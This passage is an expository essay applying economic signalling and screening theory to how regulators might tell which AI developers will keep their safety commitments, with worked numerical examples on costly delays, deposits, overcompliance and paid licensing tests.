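# Screening and signalling between regulators and AI developers over safety commitments

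## What a regulator cannot see, and the ways of finding out

Signalling and screening are two ways for one party to learn something that another party knows and may gain by hiding. Economists developed the theory in the 1970s for job and insurance markets. The same problem arises in regulating artificial intelligence (AI). The companies that build the most capable models make safety promises, and a regulator cannot tell which companies would keep a promise once breaking it became profitable.

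Suppose that two developers, Alder and Birch, publish the same safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous abilities a developer will test its models for and what it will do if a model has them. Both promise to hold back any model that fails. Two years later, each has a finished model that is worth billions in sales but fails the test. Alder shelves its model, while Birch loosens the test and releases. When the frameworks were published, no outsider could have told which company would keep its promise, because the texts were identical and neither company had yet given up any revenue to keep it. Alder is a *committed developer*, one that would keep its safety commitments even when breaking them is more profitable, and Birch is an uncommitted one.

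Real frameworks allow a course like Birch's. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance regimes, finds that under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the companies define the risks, choose the evaluation criteria and interpret the results themselves. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, in ways that some outside observers read as a weakening, no external body could object or demand a justification. A committed developer may also have good reasons to revise its policy, so an outsider who sees only the revision cannot tell whether Anthropic is committed.

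### Why asking does not help

If the regulator asked each company whether it meant what it had published, both would say yes. Economists call such answers *cheap talk*, meaning statements that affect the speaker only through how the listener responds.

Farrell and Rabin (1996) use a hiring example in *Cheap Talk* to explain when such statements carry information. A firm has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and the applicant, Sally, knows whether her ability is high or low. In the first version, a low-ability Sally gets a payoff of 0 from the demanding job and 1 from the other, so she has no reason to lie and the firm can ask her. In the next version, the demanding job is better paid, and a low-ability Sally gets 2 from it. She now claims high ability, just as a high-ability Sally would, so the firm learns nothing from the claim.

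Developers are in the position of the second Sally. Whatever a developer intends, it gains if the regulator believes it is committed, since that belief can bring market access, lighter oversight or public trust. But Farrell and Rabin describe intermediate cases, in which a speaker wants to exaggerate only a little and rough statements are still informative, and they concede that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts. A regulator can probably believe a developer that reports a flaw in software they both use, but it has much less reason to believe what that developer says about its own future restraint.

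Whether a published framework counts as cheap talk depends on what its author loses by breaking it. Customers might leave, or a court might impose a fine. If a developer could make a promise with such penalties, choosing to make one without them may itself be informative. *Does Cheap Talk Affect Market Outcomes* (2019) examined eBay listings from 2005 and 2006 in which sellers made either verifiable or unverifiable promises to give money to charity. Sellers who made unverifiable promises had lower quality ratings than those who made verifiable donations, and their listings were less likely to sell, though they fetched higher prices when they did. The drop in sales came mostly in the months after Hurricane Katrina, when both kinds of charity listing multiplied.

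A regulator that cannot tell developers apart also risks *adverse selection*, in which the better party withdraws because it gets no credit for being better. The standard illustration is the used-car market that George Akerlof described in 1970. Suppose a good car is worth 10,000 dollars to a buyer and a bad one 4,000, and half the cars are bad. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, 7,000. An owner who values a good car at 8,000 then keeps it, so only bad cars remain on sale and the price falls to 4,000. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), this happens when sellers of good products value them above the buyers' average valuation.

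If the regulator views Alder and Birch with the same average suspicion, Alder bears the cost of its delays and shelved models but gets no easier treatment in return. It may lose its market to Birch or give up its caution. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes a related mechanism, in which one laboratory weakens its standards and competition pushes the others to follow. That race could happen even if the regulator saw everything, as long as it lacked the power to act. Adverse selection comes from the regulator's ignorance, so better information can correct it.

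### Signals and screens

A developer's *type* is what it knows about itself that the regulator does not. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) uses the word this way, treating the regulator as the designer of a set of rules and model providers as agents with private information. Here, the relevant type is whether a developer is committed to safety. A regulator can learn this through screening or signalling, which economists distinguish by who moves first.

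In *signalling*, the informed party moves first, with a costly act meant to show its type. The modern form of the idea comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which job applicants acquire education before an employer, who cannot observe their productivity, makes an offer. Spence used "signal" for traits that an applicant can change at some cost, and "index" for traits that an applicant cannot change at will, such as age. An AI company's founding year is an index, and an invitation to outside auditors is a signal. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) points out that most writing on AI considers only stated commitments, although companies also give off "natural" signals in the ordinary course of business.

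In *screening*, the uninformed party moves first, by setting a test or offering a choice of terms to which different types respond differently. The idea comes from *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976), in which insurers cannot see which customers are accident-prone, so they offer two policies. One gives full cover at a high premium. The other is cheaper but has a deductible, a part of any loss that the customer must bear. Customers who expect accidents choose full cover and the others accept the deductible, so the insurers can tell them apart. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that Stiglitz used "screening" in 1975 for what economists now call signalling.

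The same act can be part of signalling or screening. A developer that opens its models to auditors before any law requires it is signalling, but if it does so to meet a regulator's condition, the regulator is screening. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes "sunk costs", which the sender accepts from the start, from "tying hands", a public commitment that harms the sender only if it backs down.

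A few more terms describe whether a signal or a screen works.

- A *separating outcome* is an equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing course alone, where the types act differently and so reveal themselves. The insurance customers with their two policies are an example.
- In a *pooling outcome* all types act alike and the act reveals nothing. Every job applicant writes "hard-working" on a CV, and no employer learns anything from the word.
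- The *single-crossing condition* requires that more of the signal cost the committed type less than it costs the uncommitted type. An evening course sorts quick students from slow ones because the slow ones need more hours to pass it.
- A *participation constraint* requires that a party do at least as well by taking part as by walking away. A driver who finds every policy too dear buys none, where the law allows it.
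- An *incentive constraint* requires that each type prefer the terms meant for it. The deductible on the cheap policy must be large enough to put off the accident-prone driver, who would otherwise take the low premium too.

Spence, who counted time and mental strain as costs as well as money, called the difference in costs his "critical assumption". If a signal costs everyone the same, everyone invests in it equally and nobody stands out. This condition is hard to meet in AI regulation. A flat fee of ten million dollars costs Alder and Birch the same sum, and if Birch is richer, the fee will burden it less. The regulator needs a cost that falls more heavily on a developer *because* it is uncommitted, such as a penalty for breaking promises.

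Both constraints apply to regulators too. If a voluntary test costs more than a pass is worth, even Alder won't take it, and if a pass is cheap and valuable enough, Birch will take it too. Asking developers to report their types becomes useful again only when both constraints hold. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* takes a central theorem of the field, the revelation principle, from earlier economic theory. Under this principle, any result that some set of rules can achieve can also be achieved by rules that ask the parties to report their types and make the true report the profitable one.

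A screen that sorts correctly can still burden the better party. In Rothschild and Stiglitz's insurance market, careful customers get only partial cover, though they could have full cover if there were no accident-prone customers. The accident-prone gain nothing from this loss. Similarly, Alder might have to spend months on tests only because Birch exists.

### The model, the developer's competence and its commitment

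A test can reveal three different things. In a restaurant, for example, a laboratory can check a dish for bacteria, and an inspector can watch whether the cooks store meat at the right temperature. Neither check shows whether the owner would throw out a suspect delivery on a busy Saturday night when nobody is looking.

For an AI developer, the dish corresponds to the model, and the question is whether it gives usable help with an attack when a tester asks. The kitchen corresponds to the developer's competence, which is its staff's ability to find such abilities, remove them and protect the model from thieves. The owner's choice on Saturday night corresponds to the developer's commitment, which is its willingness to keep a promise when that is expensive.

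A developer's willingness to act on dangers does not have to match its skill at finding them. Birch may employ excellent engineers, and it may pass every test this year because this year's model happens to be harmless. Alder may overlook a danger it would have acted on. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly notes that others may be unable to trust an actor to do its part because of either its strategic incentives or its incompetence. The remedies also differ, since better tools and training help an incompetent developer but do little about an unwilling one.

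Spence remarked in a footnote that the cost of a signal may fall with one kind of ability and not with another, so the same signal can be informative for some jobs and useless for others. A demanding safety examination that skilled teams pass easily will therefore sort developers by skill, but the regulator may learn nothing about which of them would shelve a profitable model. A model's test result bears on commitment only indirectly, through what the developer gave up to obtain it or what the developer does after a bad one.

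### Hidden type and hidden action

Commitment is also hard to test because it concerns the future. A driver's recklessness before buying insurance is a hidden type, whereas becoming careless once insured is a *hidden action*, which creates the problem economists call *moral hazard*. A safety commitment involves both. Birch's unwillingness to keep its framework is a hidden type when it signs, and Birch may later take a hidden action by quietly rerunning a test that its model fails two years later until the model passes.

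*Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection* (2025) models contracts in which both problems occur together, with a separate constraint for each. The first ensures that a party that accepts a contract finds it worthwhile to behave as the contract's designer planned, and the second ensures that each type of party chooses the contract intended for it. A regulator can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other. A developer may pass an entry test and still break its commitments afterwards, and a fine for broken promises does not identify which developers will break them where inspectors cannot look.

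A regulator has less need to know whether a developer is an Alder or a Birch if an outside body can prevent the harmful action. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks how the United States could convince rival states that it would not abuse a decisive military advantage gained through AI. It could credibly convey that it would not want to, or it could remove its own incentive or ability to do so. A developer could take the second approach by giving an outside body a veto over release, though this would help only with the decisions that the veto covers.

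Punishment falls between these two. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a race between developers who may promise each other to act safely. A developer that breaks that promise, as Birch does, is "dishonest" and may be punished by the rival that kept its promise or by an outside institution. One that acts unsafely without having promised is "honest" and escapes punishment. If the sanction were heavy enough, Birch would do better not to promise at all, and the regulator could then learn something from its silence.

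When a regulator discovers that a company has broken a safety commitment, it still cannot tell from the breach alone whether the company never meant to keep the commitment or meant to and gave way after a change of management or investors. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports that empirical researchers have the same difficulty telling adverse selection from moral hazard in insurance and labour markets. Screening and signalling models usually treat type as fixed, which is a stronger assumption for a company than for a driver buying insurance.

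### The parties and three candidate screens

Besides the developer and the regulator, an *outside tester* (a firm, institute or government body) often examines the model. *Users* buy or use it. The *public* includes people who never use the model but may still be harmed by it.

Each of these parties has its own incentives. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) models users, developers, regulators and a "commentariat" of people who publicly assess the others. A commentator can pay to investigate a developer, or save the money and classify some developers wrongly. A regulator gains from catching unsafe behaviour, but punishing lowers its payoff. An outside tester faces a choice much like the commentator's. Regulators also start at a disadvantage. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, observes that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies, and expects voluntary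 information-sharing with the US government to be insufficient as transparency becomes more costly.

Three arrangements might sort developers under these conditions. *Staged access* means releasing a model to a few users first and to more as evidence comes in. *Red-team gating* makes release depend on the result of adversarial testing, in which a "red team" tries to get the model to behave harmfully. A *licensing test* is one that a developer must pass before it can legally train or sell a model.

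Staged access and red-team gating are signals when a developer adopts them voluntarily and screens when a regulator imposes them. A licensing test is always a screen. These arrangements also differ in what they reveal. Red-teaming examines the model, and reveals something about the developer only if the developer could have ignored the result. A licensing test can examine both the model and the developer's competence, but it usually takes place before the developer is tempted to break its commitments. Staged access gives an observer several chances to see how a developer handles bad news while further sales are at stake, provided that someone other than the developer learns of the bad news.

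## Signalling models of what a developer's costly act reveals

When a developer postpones a profitable release for safety reasons, a regulator may conclude that the developer is committed to safety. Spence's hiring model, with months of delay in place of years of education, helps show when that conclusion is sound.

### A worked example

Suppose the regulator's trust is worth 100 million dollars to either Alder or Birch, because a trusted developer gets lighter oversight. Each month of delay costs Alder, the committed developer, 10 million dollars and Birch, the uncommitted one, 25 million. The regulator trusts any developer that waits at least a certain number of months, because it believes only a committed developer would wait that long.

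Neither company gains by waiting longer than this threshold, or by waiting for less time. Each therefore compares waiting exactly that long with releasing at once, which brings it no trust and no cost. The table shows what each company gains by waiting.

| Threshold | Alder's gain from waiting (millions) | Birch's gain from waiting (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 70 | 25 |
| 4 months | 60 | 0 |
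| 7 months | 30 | −75 |
| 10 months | 0 | −150 |
| 11 months | −10 | −175 |

With a three-month delay, both companies wait, and the regulator learns nothing. With a delay of four to ten months, Alder waits and Birch releases at once, so the regulator can tell them apart. Birch breaks even at four months and Alder at ten, and the usual convention is that a company that breaks even makes the choice that separates them. Beyond ten months, neither waits. Four months is the cheapest delay that separates the companies, and it costs Alder 40 million of the 100 million it gains.

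More generally, if the prize is R and a month of delay costs the committed developer *a* and the uncommitted one *b*, a delay separates the two only if it lasts between R/*b* and R/*a* months. The shortest such delay costs the committed developer R × *a*/*b*, which is 40 percent of the prize in this example. If the prize doubles, both ends of the range double, and the shortest separating delay becomes eight months.

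If each month of delay costs each company 10 million, both gain from a delay of less than ten months, break even at ten, and lose from a longer one. Alder never has a reason to wait that Birch lacks, so even a long, expensive delay would not reveal any difference between them.

The signal therefore depends on the gap between 10 and 25 million, and a regulator cannot assume that gap exists. A month of lost sales costs two similar companies about the same. Alder's cost might be lower because it uses the month for safety research it wanted to do anyway, while Birch gets nothing from the time. But a developer's cost can also be low because it is far ahead of its rivals, or because its model was not ready. If Birch had the lead and Alder had competitors close behind, their monthly costs could be reversed, and the regulator would trust the wrong company.

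### Why the regulator's beliefs matter

Any threshold from four to ten months can be self-confirming. Suppose the regulator treats a seven-month wait as the mark of commitment. Alder waits seven months, Birch does not wait, and the regulator later sees that Alder kept its promises and Birch did not. This confirms the regulator's belief, although Alder has spent 30 million more than it needed to. Spence called this loop between beliefs and behaviour "informational feedback".

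The regulator might also ignore delays, in which case nobody delays. If 70 percent of developers are committed and the regulator gives everyone 70 percent of the benefits of trust, each company gets 70 million. Alder would prefer this to the 60 million it keeps after a four-month delay. But once the regulator regards a prompt release as a bad sign, Alder has to delay, and both companies are worse off than if nobody used delay as a signal.

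The intuitive criterion, an argument from game theory, rules out some of these beliefs. Birch would lose 25 million by waiting five months even if the regulator then trusted it fully, so a regulator that sees a five-month delay should conclude that the developer is not Birch, whatever threshold it had in mind before. The same reasoning applies to every delay above four months, so only the shortest separating delay, four months, remains. The criterion also rules out the outcome in which nobody delays. If Alder waited two months and the regulator correctly concluded that it was Alder, Alder would get 80 million instead of 70, whereas Birch could get at most 50 by doing the same.

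This argument assumes the regulator knows what a month of delay costs an uncommitted developer. Suppose it believes the figure is 25 million when it is actually 15 million. Birch will then wait four months for a net gain of 40 million, and only a delay of nearly seven months would deter it.

### Four kinds of costly signal

Delay is one of many costly acts. CSET and *Demonstrating Restraint* both use a classification from international relations that sorts costly signals into four kinds, according to when the sender bears the cost and whether its size depends on what the sender does later.

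| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct on the cost | CSET's examples for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models, policy statements |
| Sunk costs | At the start | None | Testing facilities, licensing and registration requirements |
| Instalment costs | Over time | None | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for chips in data centres |
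| Reducible costs | At the start | The sender can recover some of the cost | More interpretable models, work on standards |

Both works are mainly about states, although one of CSET's three case studies covers how companies develop and release language models. CSET warns that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments. Neither work examines which of the four would cost an uncommitted developer more than a committed one, but the worked example can help answer this.

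So far in the example, trust has been worth the same to both companies, but it may be worth more to a company that intends to abuse it. Suppose that a trusted Birch could later release, with nobody watching, a model that had failed its safety test, and would gain another 150 million by doing so. Being trusted is now worth 250 million to Birch, and only a delay of at least ten months will deter it. Ten months is also the longest delay that Alder will accept. If Birch's extra gain is any larger, no delay can separate the two companies, even though each month of delay still costs Birch two and a half times as much as it costs Alder.

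Delay is a *sunk cost*, and *Demonstrating Restraint* reaches a similar conclusion about sunk costs between states. An aggressive state that expects AI to give it overwhelming power has more reason than a restrained one to avoid a preventive attack, because it would go on to dominate its rivals. It will therefore incur any sunk cost that a restrained state would. The same is true of *instalment costs*, which both kinds of state incur whatever they do later. This argument assumes that the gains from betrayal are enormous. A company may gain only modestly from breaking a safety commitment, and a sunk cost can then still distinguish developers who would keep the commitment from those who would break it.

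When an instalment cost is a yearly payment for outside verification, for example, the verifier may also catch the developer breaking a promise. An uncommitted developer has more to fear from this than a committed one, even if both pay the same amount.

*Tying hands* costs a committed developer little, because it expects to keep its word. For an uncommitted developer, the cost depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of detection. If inspectors would catch Birch half the time, a fine must exceed 300 million to outweigh the extra 150 million Birch would gain by breaking the promise. Facing such a fine, Birch does best to make the promise and keep it. The regulator still doesn't know which company is committed, but both keep the promise.

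A smaller fine may be enough if Birch can release the failed model without being trusted. It can then earn 150 million by promising nothing. If it makes the promise and breaks it, it gets 250 million less the expected fine, so any fine above 200 million makes silence better. Birch's silence then reveals its type. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, finds a similar condition for AI agents that advertise their skills to one another. Reliable and unreliable agents can separate once keeping up a false claim costs more than the claim earns.

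Often the only penalty for breaking a public promise is a loss of reputation. *Demonstrating Restraint* gives reasons to doubt that this would be enough between states. American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries may have little leverage over a state that has become much more powerful. Similarly, customers who like a new model may not mind that its developer broke a promise by releasing it, and a fine that seemed heavy when the company made its commitment may be trivial after its revenue has grown tenfold.

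*Reducible costs* avoid some of these problems, because the sender hands over something valuable at the start. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests placing assets in escrow with a third party, who returns them only if the state keeps its commitment. Suppose a developer deposits 400 million dollars for two years. At 5 percent interest, this costs Alder about 40 million in lost interest, the same as the four-month delay. Birch loses the same interest, and if it breaks its promise, it also has an even chance of losing the deposit. That adds an expected loss of 200 million, which is more than the 150 million it would gain by breaking the promise.

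A deposit still works only if someone can detect a breach and the sum is large enough to outweigh the gain from breaching. *Demonstrating Restraint* regards reducible costs as one of the more promising options but notes that there is little precedent for using them in this way. Among companies, a small developer may be committed but not have 400 million dollars to set aside, so the absence of a deposit could reflect a lack of money rather than bad intentions.

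CSET's examples of reducible costs reveal commitment less clearly. A developer that invests in interpretable models, whose internal workings people can understand, may recover the money because the research helps it keep its safety promises. But if the research also improves products, an uncommitted developer recovers the money too. Costs are most likely to reveal commitment when they depend on whether the developer later keeps its promise.

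### Exceeding the standard to burden a rival

A signal can also separate companies by their compliance costs rather than their commitment. In Denicolò's (2008) *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, a firm that can comply cheaply exceeds the legal environmental standard to persuade the government to tighten it, because a tighter standard hurts its rival more than itself.

The model has two firms and two periods. A firm can use a dirty technology, which harms the public, or a clean one, which costs more. The clean technology is either cheap or expensive for the industry as a whole, but it always costs the second firm more than the first.

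1. Both firms learn whether the clean technology is cheap or expensive, but the government does not.
2. The first firm chooses a technology for the first period. The second firm has nothing to gain from tighter rules, so it uses the dirty one.
3. The government sees the first firm's choice, revises its estimate of the cost, and decides whether to require the clean technology.
4. The firms compete again in the second period, under the new rule if there is one.

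The government wants to maximise social welfare, so it would require the clean technology if it knew the cost was low, but not if it knew the cost was high. It initially considers a low cost too unlikely to justify the requirement, so the first firm has a reason to change the government's mind.

The first firm must also gain from the rule whether the cost is low or high, which is why it needs a costly signal. If it gained only when the cost was low, it would ask for the rule only then, and the government could believe the request.

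By adopting the clean technology early, the first firm gives up some profit in the first period to earn more under the rule in the second. A lower cost makes the early loss smaller and the later gain larger, so the single-crossing condition holds. In one of Denicolò's numerical examples, with each firm's profit set to 100 when both use the dirty technology, the other profits are as follows.

| | Clean technology cheap | Clean technology expensive |
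|---|---|---|
| First firm, adopting early on its own | 100 | 56 |
| First firm, under the rule | 156 | 127 |
| Second firm, under the rule | 25 | 14 |

When the technology is cheap, the first firm loses nothing by adopting it early and gains 56 under the rule. When it is expensive, the firm gives up 44 to gain 27, which is worthwhile only if the second period counts more than about 1.65 times as much as the first, for instance because the rule will last much longer. Below that ratio, the firm adopts early only if the technology is cheap, so the government is correct to respond to early adoption with the rule.

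If the future counts for more than that, a high-cost firm will sometimes imitate a low-cost one. Suppose that the second period counts twice as much as the first, and that the government initially sees a 30 percent chance that costs are low and will regulate only if it puts that chance at 50 percent or more. In equilibrium, a high-cost firm adopts early about 43 percent of the time. Seeing early adoption therefore raises the government's estimate to exactly 50 percent, which leaves it indifferent between regulating and not. It then regulates about 82 percent of the time, which makes the high-cost firm indifferent between imitating and not. In about a quarter of all cases, the government imposes a rule that makes society worse off.

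The same costs and prior estimate also allow another equilibrium, in which the government assumes that any firm that adopts early faces high costs. It never regulates, so no firm adopts early, and the government never sees evidence against its assumption. Denicolò considers this outcome less reasonable and notes that standard refinements could eliminate it.

Two historical cases fit the model. In 1992, California introduced petrol standards that the oil industry's association strongly opposed but Arco, the largest firm, supported. Arco had developed a cleaner petrol in the 1980s and asked the state to base its 1996 standards on that fuel. A study that Denicolò cites found that the industry became more concentrated after the rules tightened. In the mid-1980s, the chemical company DuPont left an alliance of CFC producers and lobbied for tighter CFC regulation. It held patents on substitutes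 and gained considerable market power when the regulation came.

In the model, neither kind of firm cares about pollution. Early adoption accurately signals that compliance is cheap, but it does not show whether the firm would protect the environment at its own expense. Other motives could also lead a firm to adopt early. Denicolò discusses theories in which firms exceed the standard to please customers or to prevent a tougher rule, and he presents his own theory as a supplement to them because its conditions are restrictive. The Arco and DuPont cases suggest that the firms profited from regulation, but they do not prove that the firms acted for that reason.

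An AI developer with a large security team could similarly exceed a safety standard and ask the regulator to impose it on everyone, as critics of licensing suspect incumbents of doing. If the regulator only wants to know whether a tougher standard is affordable, the signal may be enough, and the standard may be a good idea even if the developer's motive is selfish. The motive matters more if the regulator is deciding which developer to trust with lighter oversight, and the signal is then of little help.

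### When a developer is better off hiding what it can do

A small change to Denicolò's assumptions gives firms the opposite incentive. In his example, the first firm profits from the rule because its cost advantage over its rival exceeds its own compliance cost. If the clean technology instead cost both firms the same, one eighth of the highest price any buyer would pay, then by Denicolò's formulas the rule would cut each firm's profit from 100 to about 77. Neither firm would want to show the government that compliance was affordable, even if the rule would benefit society.

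The regulator might also raise its demands only on the firm that has shown it can wait. Suppose Alder waits four months, and the regulator concludes that Alder can afford to wait and requires the same delay before each of its later models, with no further reward. Alder gains 60 million from the first delay but loses 40 million from each later one, so after the third model it has lost 20 million overall. Birch faces no such demand because it has never shown that it can wait.

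Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. Their usual example is the Soviet factory that exceeded its quota and received a higher one the next year, so managers learned not to exceed quotas. The delay would still cost Birch more per month than it would cost Alder, so the single-crossing condition holds. But if Alder foresees the later demands, it will release at once, and the regulator won't be able to tell them apart.

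A developer may therefore want to show that it can comply cheaply if the resulting rule would burden its rivals more, but prefer to look incapable if the rule would fall mainly on itself. A regulator could weaken the incentive to look incapable by promising to leave its demands unchanged for several years, but it would have to keep that promise after learning that it could ask for more. Denicolò's model rules out such a promise by assuming that the government decides afresh in the second period.

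### Signals that are hard to fake

The evidence a regulator sees from an AI company is often a document or a test score. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* argues that ethical statements cannot by themselves show ethical intent. They carry information only if companies that make them tend to behave differently from companies that don't. Even if the staff member who writes a set of principles is sincere, the principles may be useless for predicting what the company will do.

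*Beneficence Signaling* recommends looking for signals that are hard to fake. A gazelle that leaps high when it sees a predator shows that it is agile, because a slow gazelle cannot leap like that. The bright colours that poisonous frogs use to warn predators are easier to fake, because harmless frogs can evolve them too. Adding a cost can make an easily faked signal trustworthy, as long as honest senders can afford it. This may be a serious limit in AI, because an expensive signal may put a cautious developer out of business before the developer earns any trust.

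The paper also invokes Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Its example is a colonial bounty on dead cobras, which led people to breed them. In Spence's model, a reward does not necessarily ruin a signal, because the required signal can grow with the reward. If the reward doubled and the regulator still accepted a four-month delay, Birch would wait too, but requiring an eight-month delay would separate the companies again. The danger is greater when a developer can produce the measure without the quality behind it, for instance by publishing only the safety scores on which its model does well.

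*Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, considers how a developer could prove that it is not a significant danger to outsiders. It sets a demanding standard. Outsiders should be confident that the developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident or let thieves steal its technology, and that its statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate. They should also be confident that it does not plan to harm others, and that they would see signs of a change of plan early enough to respond. This last requirement comes closest to commitment, though a developer can break a safety promise without intending any harm.

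Brundage sees a major obstacle in the fact that the evidence a developer needs to share may compromise its security, its users' privacy or its trade secrets. Simple signalling models leave out how these risks affect what a developer loses by disclosing. The developer with the most valuable secrets loses most, and there is no reason to expect that developer to be the uncommitted one. A developer that refuses to disclose may therefore be protecting valuable technology as easily as hiding bad intentions.

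Some of Brundage's proposals would lower this cost for honest developers. Neutral auditors could confirm a claim without publishing the evidence behind it, and a law could require every company to disclose the same information, so that none would be disadvantaged by disclosing first. He also proposes rewards for whistleblowers who report, for example, that a laboratory is deceiving auditors about which model they are testing. These would be modelled on the rewards that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays for reports of fraud.

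These whistleblower rewards would mainly burden developers that make false claims. In the tying-hands example, the fine had to exceed 300 million because inspectors caught only half of all breaches. If whistleblowers raised the detection rate to three quarters, a fine of just over 200 million would be enough. Brundage notes that such a scheme would need careful design to avoid encouraging people to leak dangerous technology or create the misconduct they then report.

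### When imitation gets cheaper

AI can make some signals easier to imitate. In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, Vaccari (2026) models applicants of high or low ability who can buy AI help with a written application. The employer sees the application but not how the applicant produced it. AI saves effort for everyone, but more for weaker applicants, so the difference in effort that made a good application informative shrinks.

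Strong applicants may still be able to stand out, but they have to produce more. In one of Vaccari's numerical examples, better AI tools raise the output a strong applicant needs by about 17 percent. Total spending on signals rises by about 3 percent, even though each unit of output costs less to produce. The employer gains nothing from the extra spending, because applications already revealed ability fully before the tools improved.

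In other cases, strong and weak applicants submit the same application and the employer treats them all as average. This can happen because weak applicants save more by using the AI tool and so subscribe to it first. For a while, a weak applicant with AI can improve an application more easily than a strong applicant without it, so a slightly better application isn't evidence of a strong applicant. A strong applicant would have to submit a much better application to stand out, and the employer's recognition may not be worth it.

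In Vaccari's model, the employer can also ask for evidence that is harder for AI to produce, such as a supervised work trial. If trials can be long enough, they reveal ability on their own and nobody needs to buy AI help. But expanding trials only partway can leave the employer knowing less. In one example, 95 percent of applicants are strong. Without trials, the AI company sells its tool to strong applicants, and their applications reveal their ability. When trials can supply 90 percent of the signalling cost needed to deter weak applicants from imitating strong ones, strong applicants need much less written work, so the AI company earns more by selling to weak applicants instead. It changes its tool and prices to do so, and strong and weak applicants then submit the same signals.

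The model is about job applicants, so applying it to safety reports is an inference. Suppose Alder and Birch signal with a detailed safety report instead of a delay, and each chapter costs Alder 10 million and Birch 25 million. Alder can distinguish itself from Birch by writing four chapters, at a cost of 40 million. AI tools then reduce the cost of a chapter to 8 million for Alder and 10 million for Birch. Alder now has to write ten chapters to deter Birch from matching it, at a cost of 80 million. If the tools made a chapter cost the same for both, Alder could not distinguish itself with a report of any length.

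A regulator might respond as Vaccari's employer does, by relying less on documents and more on supervised tests, but these would mainly measure competence. A closer equivalent for commitment is a deposit that the developer loses if it breaks its promise, since better writing tools do not reduce that loss.

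## Screening models of tests and licences

A regulator can tell committed developers from others by charging a flat fee for a test that committed developers are more likely to pass. The fee would not separate them without the test. The regulator sets the test and the prize for passing, and each developer then decides whether to apply.

### When a paid test sorts developers

Let C be what a developer pays to take the test, including the cost of delay, and let R be the prize for passing, such as access to a market. An uncommitted developer passes with probability α, the false-pass rate, and a committed one with probability β, the true-pass rate. A developer that fails still pays C but does not receive R.

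On average, an uncommitted developer gains αR − C by applying, so it stays away if αR is less than C. A committed developer gains βR − C and applies if βR is more than C. The test therefore sorts them when

αR < C < βR.

Dividing by R gives α < C/R < β. The cost of the test, as a share of the prize, must lie between the two pass rates. If the pass rates are equal, no combination of cost and prize can satisfy the condition.

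*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with drug companies that know whether their drugs work. A clinical trial costs 10 million dollars. An ineffective drug passes 5 percent of the time and an effective one 80 percent. The table gives the average profit from running a trial for the paper's two prizes and for a smaller one of 10 million dollars.

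| Prize for approval (millions) | Ineffective drug (millions) | Effective drug (millions) | Who applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −9.5 | −2 | Nobody |
| 100 | −5 | 70 | Effective drugs only |
| 1,000 | 40 | 790 | Both |

The trial sorts companies correctly for any prize between 12.5 and 200 million. Above 200 million, companies with ineffective drugs apply too, and the damage depends on how many there are. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, an average of one ineffective drug passes for every 0.8 effective ones, so about 56 percent of approved drugs don't work, even though only 5 percent of ineffective drugs pass the trial.

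To restore the condition at a prize of 1 billion, Bates and colleagues suggest a stricter trial that passes only 0.5 percent of ineffective drugs, which makes bluffing unprofitable on average again. The regulator could also raise the cost of the trial above 50 million or hold the prize below 200 million. All three remedies burden effective drugs. A stricter trial usually rejects more of them, a more expensive trial keeps out those with small markets, and a smaller prize reduces what every company that passes earns.

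R is probably the most troublesome term for an AI regulator. A test that deters Birch when a model is worth 100 million will stop deterring it if market growth pushes that value past 200 million, even if the test is no less accurate. R may also be larger for Birch than for Alder, as in the earlier delay example, where trust came to be worth 250 million to Birch. Birch would then apply, because it would gain 2.5 million on average from a test that costs 10 million dollars and has a 5 percent false-pass rate.

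### Retries

The 5 percent false-pass rate is for a single attempt. If a developer can repeat the test for free and the results are independent, its chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. With a prize of 100 million, Birch would pay 10 million for an average return of 40 million. Even three attempts would make applying worthwhile, since a 14 percent chance of passing gives an average return of 14 million.

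Retries at full price do not have this effect. Each attempt costs Birch 10 million and returns 5 million on average, however many attempts came before it. If Birch kept trying until it passed, up to ten times, it would on average make about eight attempts, spend about 80 million and win about 40 million.

A discount on retries can undo this. Suppose the first attempt costs 10 million and each retry costs 1 million. If Birch fails, each retry brings in 5 million on average, more than it costs, so Birch keeps trying until it passes. Its average profit from entering is 71 million.

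Full-price retries also give no protection when a single attempt is profitable. At a prize of 1 billion, a company with a useless drug gains an average of 40 million per attempt, so it would repeat the trial until it passed. If all 21 companies in the example did this, 20 of the 21 approved drugs would be useless.

Red-team gating is vulnerable to repeated attempts when developers run the tests themselves. Preparing a test may be expensive, but rerunning it on a slightly altered model may cost little. An outsider who sees only the final result cannot know how many failures came before it. The regulator would need either to make each new attempt as burdensome as the first, for instance through a waiting period, or to take the earlier failures into account.

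### Licences that grow with the evidence

A pass-or-fail test gives the same reward for a narrow pass as for an overwhelming one. Bates and colleagues consider a more flexible arrangement where the company chooses a licence from a menu, pays C for a trial, and may then earn up to a limit that depends on the result. The regulator wants a menu that no company with an ineffective drug can profit from on average.

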